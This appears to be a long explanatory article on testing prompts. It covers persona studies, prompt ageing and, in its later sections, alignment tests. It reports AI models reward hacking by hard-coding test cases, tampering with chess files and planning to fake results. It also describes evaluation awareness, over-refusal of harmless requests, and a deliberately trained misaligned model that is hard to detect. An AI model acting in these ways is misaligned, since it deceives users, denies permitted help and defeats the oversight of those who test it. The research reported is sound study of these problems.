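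Goedecke thinks people were fooled because o3 was already good at the task. Someone who writes an elaborate prompt and then gets an excellent answer will tend to credit the prompt, and asking o3 would usually produce the same explanation. He also ran the basic prompt on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had median errors of about 160 km. A newer model isn't always better at a particular task, which is another reason to run a new baseline for each model.

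### "Please" and "I order you"

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have published the best-known series of retests, called Prompting Science. The first report helps explain why so many people believe in prompts that make no overall difference.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times under each of several prompts. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". Switching between these two changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points. The polite prompt did better on some questions and worse on others, and the differences cancelled out over the whole test.

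A 60-point difference on one question is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error with 100 answers to each prompt is at most about 7 points. The effect is real, but it applies only to that question. A user who tries a polite prompt on a favourite problem may see the model go from mostly wrong to mostly right, get the same result in ten repeats, and conclude that politeness works in general. Correcting that mistake requires testing more questions rather than rerunning the same one.

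The formatting instruction had a more consistent effect, and scores fell when Meincke and colleagues removed it. Their results also depend on what counts as success. When success required a model to answer a question correctly all 100 times, most of the prompts did barely better than random guessing. A company that needs the same right answer every time should compare prompts on consistency as well as average accuracy.

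The second report, from June 2025, tested step-by-step prompts. Models without built-in reasoning improved slightly on average, but their answers became more variable, so they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer. The third report, from August 2025, tested prompts that threatened the models or offered them tips. Neither had a significant general effect on accuracy, though accuracy on individual questions again rose or fell a lot.

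### Expert personas

The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested the advice, once standard in AI companies' own guides, to give the model an expert role. The six models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

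The personas included world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who believes that the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's score, even when the field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. All five expert personas improved the score of the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineer persona adding 8.9 points.

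The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised its score by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, but it may be chance, because they made dozens of comparisons. The five gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash are harder to dismiss as chance, although they all depend on the same baseline, so they aren't independent.

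Less knowledgeable personas often lowered accuracy. The toddler persona did so in four of the six models, according to the magazine Knowledge at Wharton. A mismatched expert persona could also stop a model from answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, cast as an expert in an unrelated field, declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. These results show that personas change how models behave, so the models weren't ignoring the expert personas that failed to improve accuracy.

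Two limits of the study qualify its title's claim that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. First, every condition used the same default system prompt, which already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what a persona adds to a prompt that mildly compliments the model. Second, the confidence intervals that Basil and colleagues give for the two gains above extend about six to seven points in each direction, because 25 attempts at the same 198 questions don't remove the variation between questions. Intervals that wide can rule out a 15-point gain for a particular model, but often can't rule out a three-point gain.

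### The dispute over the persona study

In March 2026, Mullens and Shen argued that the Wharton result came from cut-off answers, poor experimental design and faulty questions in GPQA. They also reported gains from personas in their own trials.

The complaint about cut-off answers could matter most, because a token limit lowers the score more under whichever prompt makes the model write more. If the limit cuts off 3% of the answers in the baseline and 8% with the persona, and the model would have got 70% of them right, the limit lowers the baseline score by 2.1 points and the persona score by 5.6. That is enough to hide a real gain of 3.5 points. Anyone with the saved outputs can check this by counting the cut-off answers under each prompt. If the counts are similar, the limit lowered both scores by about the same amount, and the comparison still holds.

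Faulty questions are a weaker objection because they affect scores under both prompts. If 20 of the 198 answers in the key were wrong, a persona that added five points on the other 178 questions would still add about 4.5 points overall. Errors in GPQA also can't explain why five of the six models failed to improve on MMLU-Pro.

The design can be criticized for the reasons above and because the test covered only multiple-choice questions. These limits leave open the possibility of small gains, but they aren't evidence for them.

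Mullens and Shen have to hold their own trials to the same standards. They need to give both prompts the same token limit and count the cut-off answers for each. Anyone who removes faulty questions has to choose them without knowing which prompt did better on them, because dropping a dozen questions that the persona happened to miss can create a gain. Mullens and Shen also need to test a placebo prompt and report how many personas they tried.

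The most informative experiment would repeat the Wharton test and change one thing at a time, first raising the token limit and then removing the faulty questions. A gain after either change would show what had gone wrong. A gain in a trial with different prompts, models and questions would show only that some personas help in some settings, as Basil and colleagues already found with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

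### A later test with more controls

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested much longer expert prompts on a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. His organisation, K-Dense, publishes 503 free profiles that tell an AI agent how to work like a particular kind of scientist. The median profile is about 2,500 words long. He compared the matching profile with four other system prompts on nine sets of science questions, totalling 4,488 questions. He put the answer format in the user's message so that it was the same for every system prompt.

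The differences from the baseline, "You are a helpful assistant", follow from his published comparisons:

| System prompt | Average difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| The profile's first sentence, which states the role | −0.1 points |
| A long guide to careful science, with no particular field | +0.3 |
| The profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 |
| The matching profile | −0.6 |

The 95% interval for the matching profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so an average gain of even one point is unlikely for this model and these questions. This estimate is far more precise than the Wharton result for any single model. Kassis reported a null result about his own organisation's product, so bias in favour of the prompts is unlikely to explain it. He ran only one model, at a low reasoning setting, and hasn't released the raw results.

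His experiments also illustrate the problem with cut-off answers. The model attempted 60 bioinformatics problems using software tools, and succeeded 46.7% of the time with the profile and 56.7% with the baseline. Each attempt had a limit of 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens, and the harness resent the whole profile at every step. As a result, 88 of 180 attempts with the profile hit a limit, compared with 61 for the baseline. In the first of the three runs, the attempts that finished had almost identical success rates, 87.9% and 87.8%. A tester who ignored the limits could easily have concluded that the profile makes the model worse at biology. But the similar rates don't prove that the model reasoned equally well under both prompts, because the prompt may have changed which problems it finished.

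An error in the opposite direction almost occurred on SuperGPQA, the largest set of questions. The company's service failed to answer 27.9% of requests with the short baseline, but only 1.2% of those with the profile. If Kassis had counted the failed requests as wrong answers, the profile would have appeared to raise the score from 54.0% to 71.6%. After he resent them, the gain was 0.8 points. The unrelated profile and the general guide prevented the failures just as well, so the cause was something about long prompts, though nobody knows what. Without those two controls, the 17.6-point difference would have looked like an effect of the expert persona.

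### Where personas may still help

Most of these experiments measure whether the model picks the right answer. People also use personas for advice, planning and explanations, which have no answer key. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions, with 38 expert roles in six fields. Overall scores hardly differed, but the roles made answers seem more expert and better organised, though harder to read and less direct. They helped most in medicine and psychology. Language models judged the answers, so part of the apparent expertise may be style.

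Some of the improvement from personas seems to be substantive. In an example from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a model with no persona planned a generic analysis of clinical data. As a "data scientist", it chose methods suited to medical data and to brain injuries, and its rating for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2. But more expert-sounding answers also contain more specific claims, any of which could be wrong. The same paper found unsupported details in 7.3% of the answers that a large Qwen model wrote with personas. About a third of these details were invented or unsourced statistics, and a quarter were names of people, products or institutions.

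Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, similarly told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less for factual work than people once assumed, but are "still immensely useful" for changing the kind of response. Testing a claim about tone or depth requires people who know the field to check the answers for errors, since a multiple-choice test can't measure those qualities and a model judge may miss the errors.

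### How to tell whether a prompt has aged

A prompt that worked on last year's model may do nothing on this year's. To find out, a tester needs four scores: the old and new models, each with and without the prompt. Suppose the invented protocol produces these results:

| | Without the protocol | With the protocol | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 139 of 198 | 155 of 198 | 16 questions |
| New model | 172 of 198 | 173 of 198 | 1 question |

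The new model scores 172 without the protocol and 173 with it. Someone who keeps the protocol when switching to the new model sees the score rise from 155 to 173, and may mistakenly think that the two work well together.

Showing that the gain has shrunk is harder than showing that it existed. If 12 questions went from wrong to right on the new model and 11 from right to wrong, the standard error of its gain is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the old model. The gain fell by 7.6 points, with a standard error of √(3.1² + 2.4²) ≈ 4.0. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 15.4 points, which just includes zero, so even a drop this large could be chance. Choosing among ten drafts also inflated the old model's 16-question gain, which makes a drop likely on any model.

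Rudyk and colleagues' study of ageing has the same difficulty. They tested three pairs of older and newer models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the 195 Python tasks. These are the average gains over the plain task in three runs, converted to percentage points. The last column is for a prompt that shows both correct and incorrect worked explanations:

| Model | Solved examples | Step by step | Correct and incorrect explanations |
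|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that how a prompt's effect changes between model versions depends on the model family. Solved examples helped GPT-4o less than they helped its predecessor, but they helped the newer Qwen model more than the older one. The phrase "step by step" helped only the small Mistral model.

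The pattern is plausible but rests on little data. The largest gain is about ten of 195 tasks, or 5 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points. The fall from 4.3 to 1.2 points in the GPT models is a difference of six tasks. The Mistral comparison is also partly a comparison of model sizes, since the newer model has about 17 times as many parameters. The safest conclusion is that a result from one model family is weak evidence about another. The re-reading gains, which appeared only in Llama 3, are consistent with this.

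### Old tools against a newer model

Prompts can also become obsolete because a newer model does the job without help. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Next Model?*, using 35 papers from the 2026 edition of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Each paper describes a tool built around a language model, often with several agents, repeated attempts or carefully designed reasoning steps. The researchers had a model read each paper and write a single prompt for the same task, then ran that prompt without refining it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no tools.

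The single prompt beat the published tool in 13 papers (37%), lost in 13, and had mixed results in 9. The researchers' upper figure of 63% also counts the mixed results, some of which are doubtful wins. In a search for security flaws in blockchain programs, for example, the single prompt found all 111 flaws while the published tool found 103, but the prompt also raised at least 176 false alarms and the tool raised none.

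The researchers tested only two of the four combinations of method and model, the old tool on an old model and a simple prompt on a new one, so they can't say how much of the difference came from the model. One of the tools, built on GPT-4.1 mini, solved 61.9% of a set of Java tasks, while the single prompt with Sonnet 4.6 solved 78.9%. The tool might have scored even higher with Sonnet 4.6. To save money, the researchers also ran many of the tests on only part of the original data, and newer models may have seen more of the older benchmarks in training. The result is useful to someone deciding whether to build such a tool, but it doesn't show that the techniques never worked.

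A second comparison in the study is much cleaner because it used the same model throughout. Salsabil and colleagues wrote another version of each prompt that added the paper's method as a list of steps. These steps are a kind of reasoning protocol, based on a method that experts had designed for the task. The version without the steps did better for 14 papers, the version with them did better for 12, and the results were mixed for 9. The steps made the prompts 80% longer on average and the whole test about 15% more expensive. Many of the steps depended on software that the model couldn't run, and Salsabil and colleagues suspect that these only distracted it.

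The tools that still beat the single prompt usually gave the model something it couldn't work out for itself. The single prompt lost to four of the five tools with specialised rules or procedures for a field. It also lost to a tool that gave the model the results of a separate program analysis, by 43.1 to 90.8 on a combined measure of precision and completeness. But it beat all three tools that generated several answers and chose among them, and five of the nine that divided the task into reasoning steps. The groups are small, but the results are what one would expect, since an improved model still lacks information it isn't given and may already use a reasoning strategy by default.

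### Anthropic deletes most of a system prompt

AI companies' own prompts also become outdated with newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

The post describes some of the cuts. The old prompt told the model to write almost no comments, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. That rule was wrong for users who wanted comments and sometimes contradicted their instructions. The new prompt tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed repeated instructions, which older models had sometimes needed, and examples of how to use tools. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the post, said in The Decoder's *Anthropic says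 it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples tend to limit the newest models, which can think of better approaches themselves.

The announcement is limited evidence because Anthropic didn't publish the scores, the number of tasks or the smallest loss its tests could have detected. Failing to measure a loss doesn't establish that the two prompts perform equally well. Anthropic also moved some of the text instead of deleting it. The instructions for checking work and reviewing code are now in separate files that the model opens when needed, and advice about tools is in the tools' descriptions. The change therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of the old content was useless, though it does show that Anthropic was confident enough in the shorter prompt to use it in a major product. OpenAI reported something similar when it removed instructions from its prompts for GPT-5.6.

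Anthropic still tells developers building their own agents to spend a lot of time on the system prompt, mainly to explain what the product is and what the model should do in it. It suggests using a software project's accompanying files to warn of quirks that the model couldn't infer from the code. A company changing models can apply this advice by first cutting its old system prompt down to the facts about its product. It can then run the short and full versions on the same few hundred tasks and restore the older instructions that improve the results.

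## Claims about alignment tests

Some people who publish system prompts claim that their prompts make a model more honest or safer, not just more capable. These claims are more plausible than most claims about capability, because a frontier model is often already able to behave well and may only need an instruction to do it. But a safety score can also rise because the model has detected that it is being tested, or because it has started to refuse harmless requests.

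### What alignment tests measure

An alignment test measures how a model behaves when it could behave differently, rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on testing the new model, describes one such set of tests. For each model audited, an AI investigator ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, and a judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures. These include sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement with bad ideas), deceiving users, helping with fraud and other misuse, ignoring explicit constraints, and refusing harmless requests.

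Other tests look for cheating, which researchers often call reward hacking. They give the model a task with a loophole, such as a scoring program it can edit, and count how often it uses the loophole instead of doing the work.

Prompting a model to give the right answer won't help it solve an integral that is beyond its ability, but any model that can write a program can also stop and report that a test looks wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 planned to fake a result by finding the correct answer in the scoring system's memory. When METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

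Ordinary instructions can also be ambiguous. If a user asks for a program that follows a description and passes all the tests, but one test contradicts the description, it is unclear which the model should follow. A sentence stating which takes priority supplies the missing information and can change the model's behaviour in most such cases.

### Telling a model not to cheat

One of the clearest controlled cases is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for example by putting a bug in a test. The right response is to report the problem. A cheating model writes code that recognises the faulty test and returns whatever number it expects. In one condition, Anthropic added four sentences to the request, the last of which was "Please tell me if the problem is unreasonable instead of hard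 coding test cases!" These are the shares of tasks on which the models cheated:

| Model | Plain request | With the four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |

In one task, a test expected 0.152621 where the correct value was about 0.8427. After the plain request, Claude Opus 4 added a special case to pass the test and mentioned it at the end of its reply. With the extra sentences, it reported the error instead and said it did so because the user had asked.

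Anthropic's caption under its results still says the prompt reduced Opus 4's cheating "by over 9×". That matches an earlier cheating rate of 5% with the prompt, which Anthropic later corrected to 19%. On the corrected figures, the prompt reduced cheating 2.7-fold for Opus 4 and about sevenfold for Sonnet 4.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) directly compares four instructions that range from loose to strict. It alters the tests in two programming benchmarks so that no correct program can pass, for example by adding a second test that requires a different answer to the same question. Any program that passes must therefore have cheated. All four instructions tell the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also tells it to pass every test, while the strictest tells it to look for faulty tests and, if it finds one, to stop and explain the fault.

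On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions only dropped the demand to pass all the tests. Performance on the original, solvable problems did not differ significantly across the four instructions, so there is no sign that the strictest one made the models worse at programming.

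The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. The strict instruction reduced cheating only from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. When the researchers changed a single expected value instead of adding a contradictory test, GPT-5 with the strict instruction cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the short problems. The SWE-bench harness also had more tools, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Someone who tested the instruction only on short problems would greatly overestimate its effect on real software work.

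Giving the models an approved way to stop and report a flawed task helped more. Zhong and colleagues told them to submit a set phrase if they found an error, which ended the attempt and flagged it for a human. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Instructions that did nothing or backfired

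METR had less success with o3. The task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR tried four additions to the prompt, each in 20 runs. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. The fourth addition presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

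Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since a fall from 15 cheating runs to 10, for example, would not be statistically significant. But twenty runs are enough to rule out a drop as large as the one Anthropic saw in Claude Sonnet 4. BlueDot's *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench* independently repeated the plain condition and found that o3 cheated in all ten runs.

The same instruction can reduce cheating on one task and barely affect it on another. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a test in which models had to beat a chess program that was too strong for them, with access to the files that ran the game. o3 tried to tamper with the game in 72% of runs, but in only 12% when told "Please don't cheat". In a shortened version of a METR task, o3 proposed to cheat in 98% of runs, and the same sentence barely helped. Telling the model not to bypass the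 task, with copying the reference solution as an example, did work there. Telling it to do the task properly and not to copy the weights or modify the scoring function did not. The researchers conclude that such tests are noisy and easy to game.

An instruction may increase the behaviour it forbids. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible computer tasks, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist, with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged workarounds. According to a summary of the results, *Reward Hacking*, the discouraging prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate of workarounds from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. On impossible programming tasks, a prompt against cheating reduced cheating by both models, from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

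The increase for Opus 4.6 may be due to chance. In an unpaired comparison, a rise from 24.0% to 31.6% is statistically significant only with about 265 or more attempts under each prompt. The increase is still a good reason to test an instruction on each model and each kind of task.

The headline of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* can cause confusion, because the article covers Anthropic experiments that used the prompts during training. The result doesn't show that adding such a prompt to a finished model makes it lie.

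### How noisy the scores are

Small changes in wording affect alignment tests as well as ability tests, but the effects are hard to predict. In a five-day project in 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme took three alignment tests, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy. They rewrote the user prompts in 26 ways that kept the meaning, such as adding typos or changing the tone, and ran the rewritten tests on 14 models. Almost every kind of rewriting raised some scores and lowered others, and the effects showed no clear overall pattern for larger changes or weaker models.

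The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently made the models more sycophantic. Weaker models seemed more susceptible to it, although a few Llama models accounted for most of that trend. The participants acknowledge that this is one result picked from many.

The experiment was too small to measure most individual effects. The honesty test had only two base questions, and each model answered each rewritten question four times. With eight answers per rewriting, one answer moves the score by 12.5 points, and the standard error at a score of 50% is about 18 points. On the sycophancy test, though, scores for almost all the models changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. The wording therefore probably matters, but differently for each model and test. Testing a new system prompt with several phrasings of each scenario would show whether the prompt's effect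 depends on a particular phrasing.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared whole system prompts in *PersistBench*. Their benchmark gives a model stored facts about a user and checks whether the model brings irrelevant ones into its answers, or agrees with the user's stored beliefs when it should be objective. They tested five models with three general prompts, based on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using 50 samples for each measure, and found no systematic difference between the prompts.

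Individual models' results varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought in irrelevant memories in 38% of samples with the ChatGPT-style and Gemini-style prompts and in 50% with the Claude-style one. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 74% of samples with the ChatGPT-style prompt and in 64% with each of the others. An unpaired difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so both differences could easily be due to chance. A tester who ran only one of these models could have reported a 10- or 12-point effect. For the same reason, 50 samples can't show that the three prompts are equally safe.

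The scoring also makes improvements in sycophancy hard to see. PersistBench counts a sample as a failure if any of three answers fails. Suppose a prompt cuts the chance that a single answer is sycophantic from 80% to 50%. If the answers are independent, the failure rate falls only from 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). This rule makes sense for a developer who wants no bad answers, but anyone comparing prompts should report the failure rate for single answers too.

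### What a better score can hide

Even a large and repeatable improvement may be narrower than it looks, or may come with a cost that the test doesn't measure.

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The instruction names the tested behaviour | Scenarios of a kind the prompt doesn't mention |
| The prompt makes the model suspect a test | Realistic scenarios, and a count of runs in which the model mentions testing |
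| The model refuses too much | Harmless requests and solvable tasks |
| The model becomes less accurate | An ability test with the same system prompt |
| The effect fades in long conversations | The same scenario early and late in a conversation |
| The rule gets lost among others | The complete product prompt, with every rule scored |

Anthropic's four sentences warn against hard-coding test cases, and its test counts hard-coded test cases. The test fairly measures whether the instruction prevents hard-coding, but it can't show that the model has become more honest in general. To check for that, the tester should finalize the prompt and then have somebody else write scenarios with different temptations, such as the missing email or the unbeatable chess program.

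A narrow rule can also leave a loophole. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes that model's system card on a case where the model got around a customer-service policy against modifications by finding an indirect path to the same change. Clearer wording, added only after someone had discovered the loophole, stopped this by stating explicitly that the policy was intended to prevent any path to modification.

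### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A sentence such as "tell me if any of the tests are incorrect" could be a clue, because few ordinary users would write it. If so, the model might behave well in the test but revert to its previous behaviour in real use.

*Some additional thoughts on reward seeking in this model*, a researcher's comment, says that part of the improvement from o3's safety training came from the model learning to behave better when it recognised an alignment test, and that o3 still cheats in real use. This evidence concerns training rather than prompts, but a prompt that makes tests easier to recognise could have a similar effect.

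To check, a tester can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Suppose the author of the invented protocol runs 100 impossible tasks, and the number of runs in which the model cheats falls from 30 to 10:

| | Plain model | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test | 2 of 20 runs cheat | 2 of 60 runs cheat |
| Doesn't mention a test | 28 of 80 runs cheat | 8 of 40 runs cheat |

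The protocol cut cheating from 30% to 10% of runs, but it also tripled the number of runs in which the model mentioned a test, from 20 to 60 in 100. In runs where the model didn't mention one, cheating fell less, from 35% to 20%. If the model had still mentioned a test in only 20 of 100 runs with the protocol, it would have cheated in about 17 runs instead of 10. So roughly a third of the 20-point improvement may come from evaluation awareness.

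That estimate is rough, because the model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. Remarks about testing are also an imperfect measure of suspicion. Anthropic found about 30% more of them in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6, but attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrases them. A better check is to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic based some of its scenarios on real sessions that had led to bad behaviour, and gave the model working tools on isolated computers.

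### Refusing too much

The easiest way to score well on a test of harmful requests is to refuse everything. Suppose a safety prompt raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 55% to 75%, but also raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 3% to 15%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the model refuses two more harmful ones and about 1,200 more harmless ones. The increase in harmless refusals would probably be smaller in a real product, since tests of over-refusal often use harmless requests that sound dangerous. But a tester who sent only harmful requests would miss the increase.

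Developers see the same trade-off when they train models. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. It was also less sycophantic, but this came with some "wet blanket" responses.

Pulipaka and colleagues included a control for this problem in PersistBench. A hundred of its 500 samples require the model to use a stored fact, such as a dietary restriction, so a model can't get a good overall result by ignoring its memories. The researchers also tested four alternative sets of memory instructions on five models. Telling the models to ignore memories by default reduced safety failures but made the models less helpful. A prompt written by the optimising program GEPA balanced safety and helpfulness better by telling the models to use relevant memories but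 not to treat the user's beliefs as facts. It mainly helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and sycophancy stayed high in the other three models.

The safety scores would be misleading without the control. For example, a filter that withheld memories from the models cut irrelevant use of memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14% at its strictest setting. But the models also failed 97% of the samples where they needed a memory, up from 20%.

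The tests of cheating need a similar control, because a model that flagged every task for human attention would never cheat. Zhong and colleagues also let the models flag the original, solvable problems, and found only a fairly small loss in performance.

### Safer personas and lower accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, measured both safety and knowledge. They gave small open models a "Safety Monitor" persona and counted how often they refused harmful requests in three benchmarks. They also gave the models personas of subject experts and tested them on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge:

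| Model | Refusals, default prompt | Refusals, safety persona | MMLU, default prompt | MMLU, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.5% | 87.4% | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 34.4% |

The paper's most prominent safety result is for Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick models into harmful answers. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals on 79 prompts. The paper's full results show that the 53.2% baseline used an empty system prompt. With Qwen's two-sentence default prompt, which most users would have, the refusal rate was 55.7%, so the gain over that prompt is slightly smaller.

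The safety gains and the MMLU losses come from different personas, so the comparison doesn't show that making a model safer makes it less accurate. To measure how much the Safety Monitor persona lowers accuracy, if at all, a tester would have to run MMLU with it.

Some of the MMLU losses may not reflect lost knowledge either. Hu and colleagues took whichever of the four letters the model rated as most probable, rather than having it write out an answer. With a persona, Llama's score on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that was only less sure of its facts should still do better than guessing, so the persona probably disturbed the choice of letter. A test with written answers would help settle this.

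All three safety benchmarks contain harmful requests, and none measures refusals of harmless ones. The persona includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary refusals, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models followed it. The models in the last two rows of the table learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and according to the researchers, this erased their safety training. The persona had almost no effect on them, which fits the idea that a prompt can bring out good behaviour only if the model has already learned it.

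### Long conversations and long lists of rules

Most alignment tests consist of one request and one reply, while a system prompt has to work for a whole conversation. If a model has a 99% chance of following a rule at each turn, independent of the other turns, it has about a 61% chance of following it for 50 turns in a row (0.99⁵⁰). Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview measures "character drift", the loss of good traits during very long interactions.

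Some failures don't become more common as a conversation gets longer. Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations, and the models failed about as often as when the question came first. This suggests that single questions are a reasonable substitute for long conversations on this benchmark. It doesn't show that a defensive prompt keeps working in long conversations. Testing that would require running the same conversations with and without the prompt.

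How well a model follows a new rule also depends on the rest of the system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules about what to say in particular situations. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew. The test had no hostile users or conflicting instructions. The real system prompts that the researchers collected averaged 5.1 such rules.

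Newer models probably do better, but small error rates still add up. If errors are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time has a 77% chance of following five rules at once and a 36% chance of following twenty. Someone who adds an anti-cheating rule to a long product prompt should therefore check whether the model still follows the other rules.

Mu and colleagues also wrote tests that are useful for checking any safety prompt. In some, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task come before the request being tested. They also found that a model that follows an instruction in the user's message doesn't always follow the same instruction in the system prompt. In the experiments on cheating, Anthropic's four sentences were part of the user's request, so anyone who moves them to a system prompt needs to test them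 again.

### Behaving better when told to

A prompt that makes a model behave better is valuable even if it doesn't change the model's underlying tendencies. Most people use a model through a product that always includes a system prompt, so the model's behavior with that prompt is what matters to them. A company can also change a prompt much faster than it can retrain a model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the Claude app's system prompt had largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems.

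Obeying such instructions is also a safety property in itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on about four-fifths of the impossible tasks, whether or not the user asked it not to. Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on half of them by default, but almost always stopped when asked. Sonnet 4 is therefore much easier for users to control, which Anthropic treats as an improvement separate from its lower default rate of cheating.

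The weakness is that another prompt can push the model in the opposite direction. The chess experiment tested this by replacing "Please don't cheat" with "Please win at all costs". These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to tamper with the game:

| Model | "Don't cheat" | No addition | "At all costs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12% | 72% | 76% |
| o1-preview | 0% | 16% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

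When told "Please don't cheat", o1-preview did as well as Claude Opus 4. The other two columns show that only Opus 4 behaved well without the instruction and under pressure to win. Opus 4 still cheated on half of Anthropic's impossible programming tasks, so these results don't establish that it is honest in general. Running all three conditions makes it much easier to tell whether a model behaves well by default or only when told to.

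"Better aligned" is a much stronger claim than "behaves better with this prompt". It implies that the model would also behave well without the instruction, in situations nobody anticipated and when it doesn't suspect a test. Even a wide range of ordinary tests may not establish that. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers deliberately trained to cheat. The model took part in all their simulations of recent unauthorised cyberattacks, yet they found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that it was misaligned.

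## How much evidence to require

How much a positive test result should change someone's mind depends partly on how plausible the claim was beforehand. This matters a lot for system prompts because people try many of them and mostly publish the ones that seemed to work.

### From a test result to a belief

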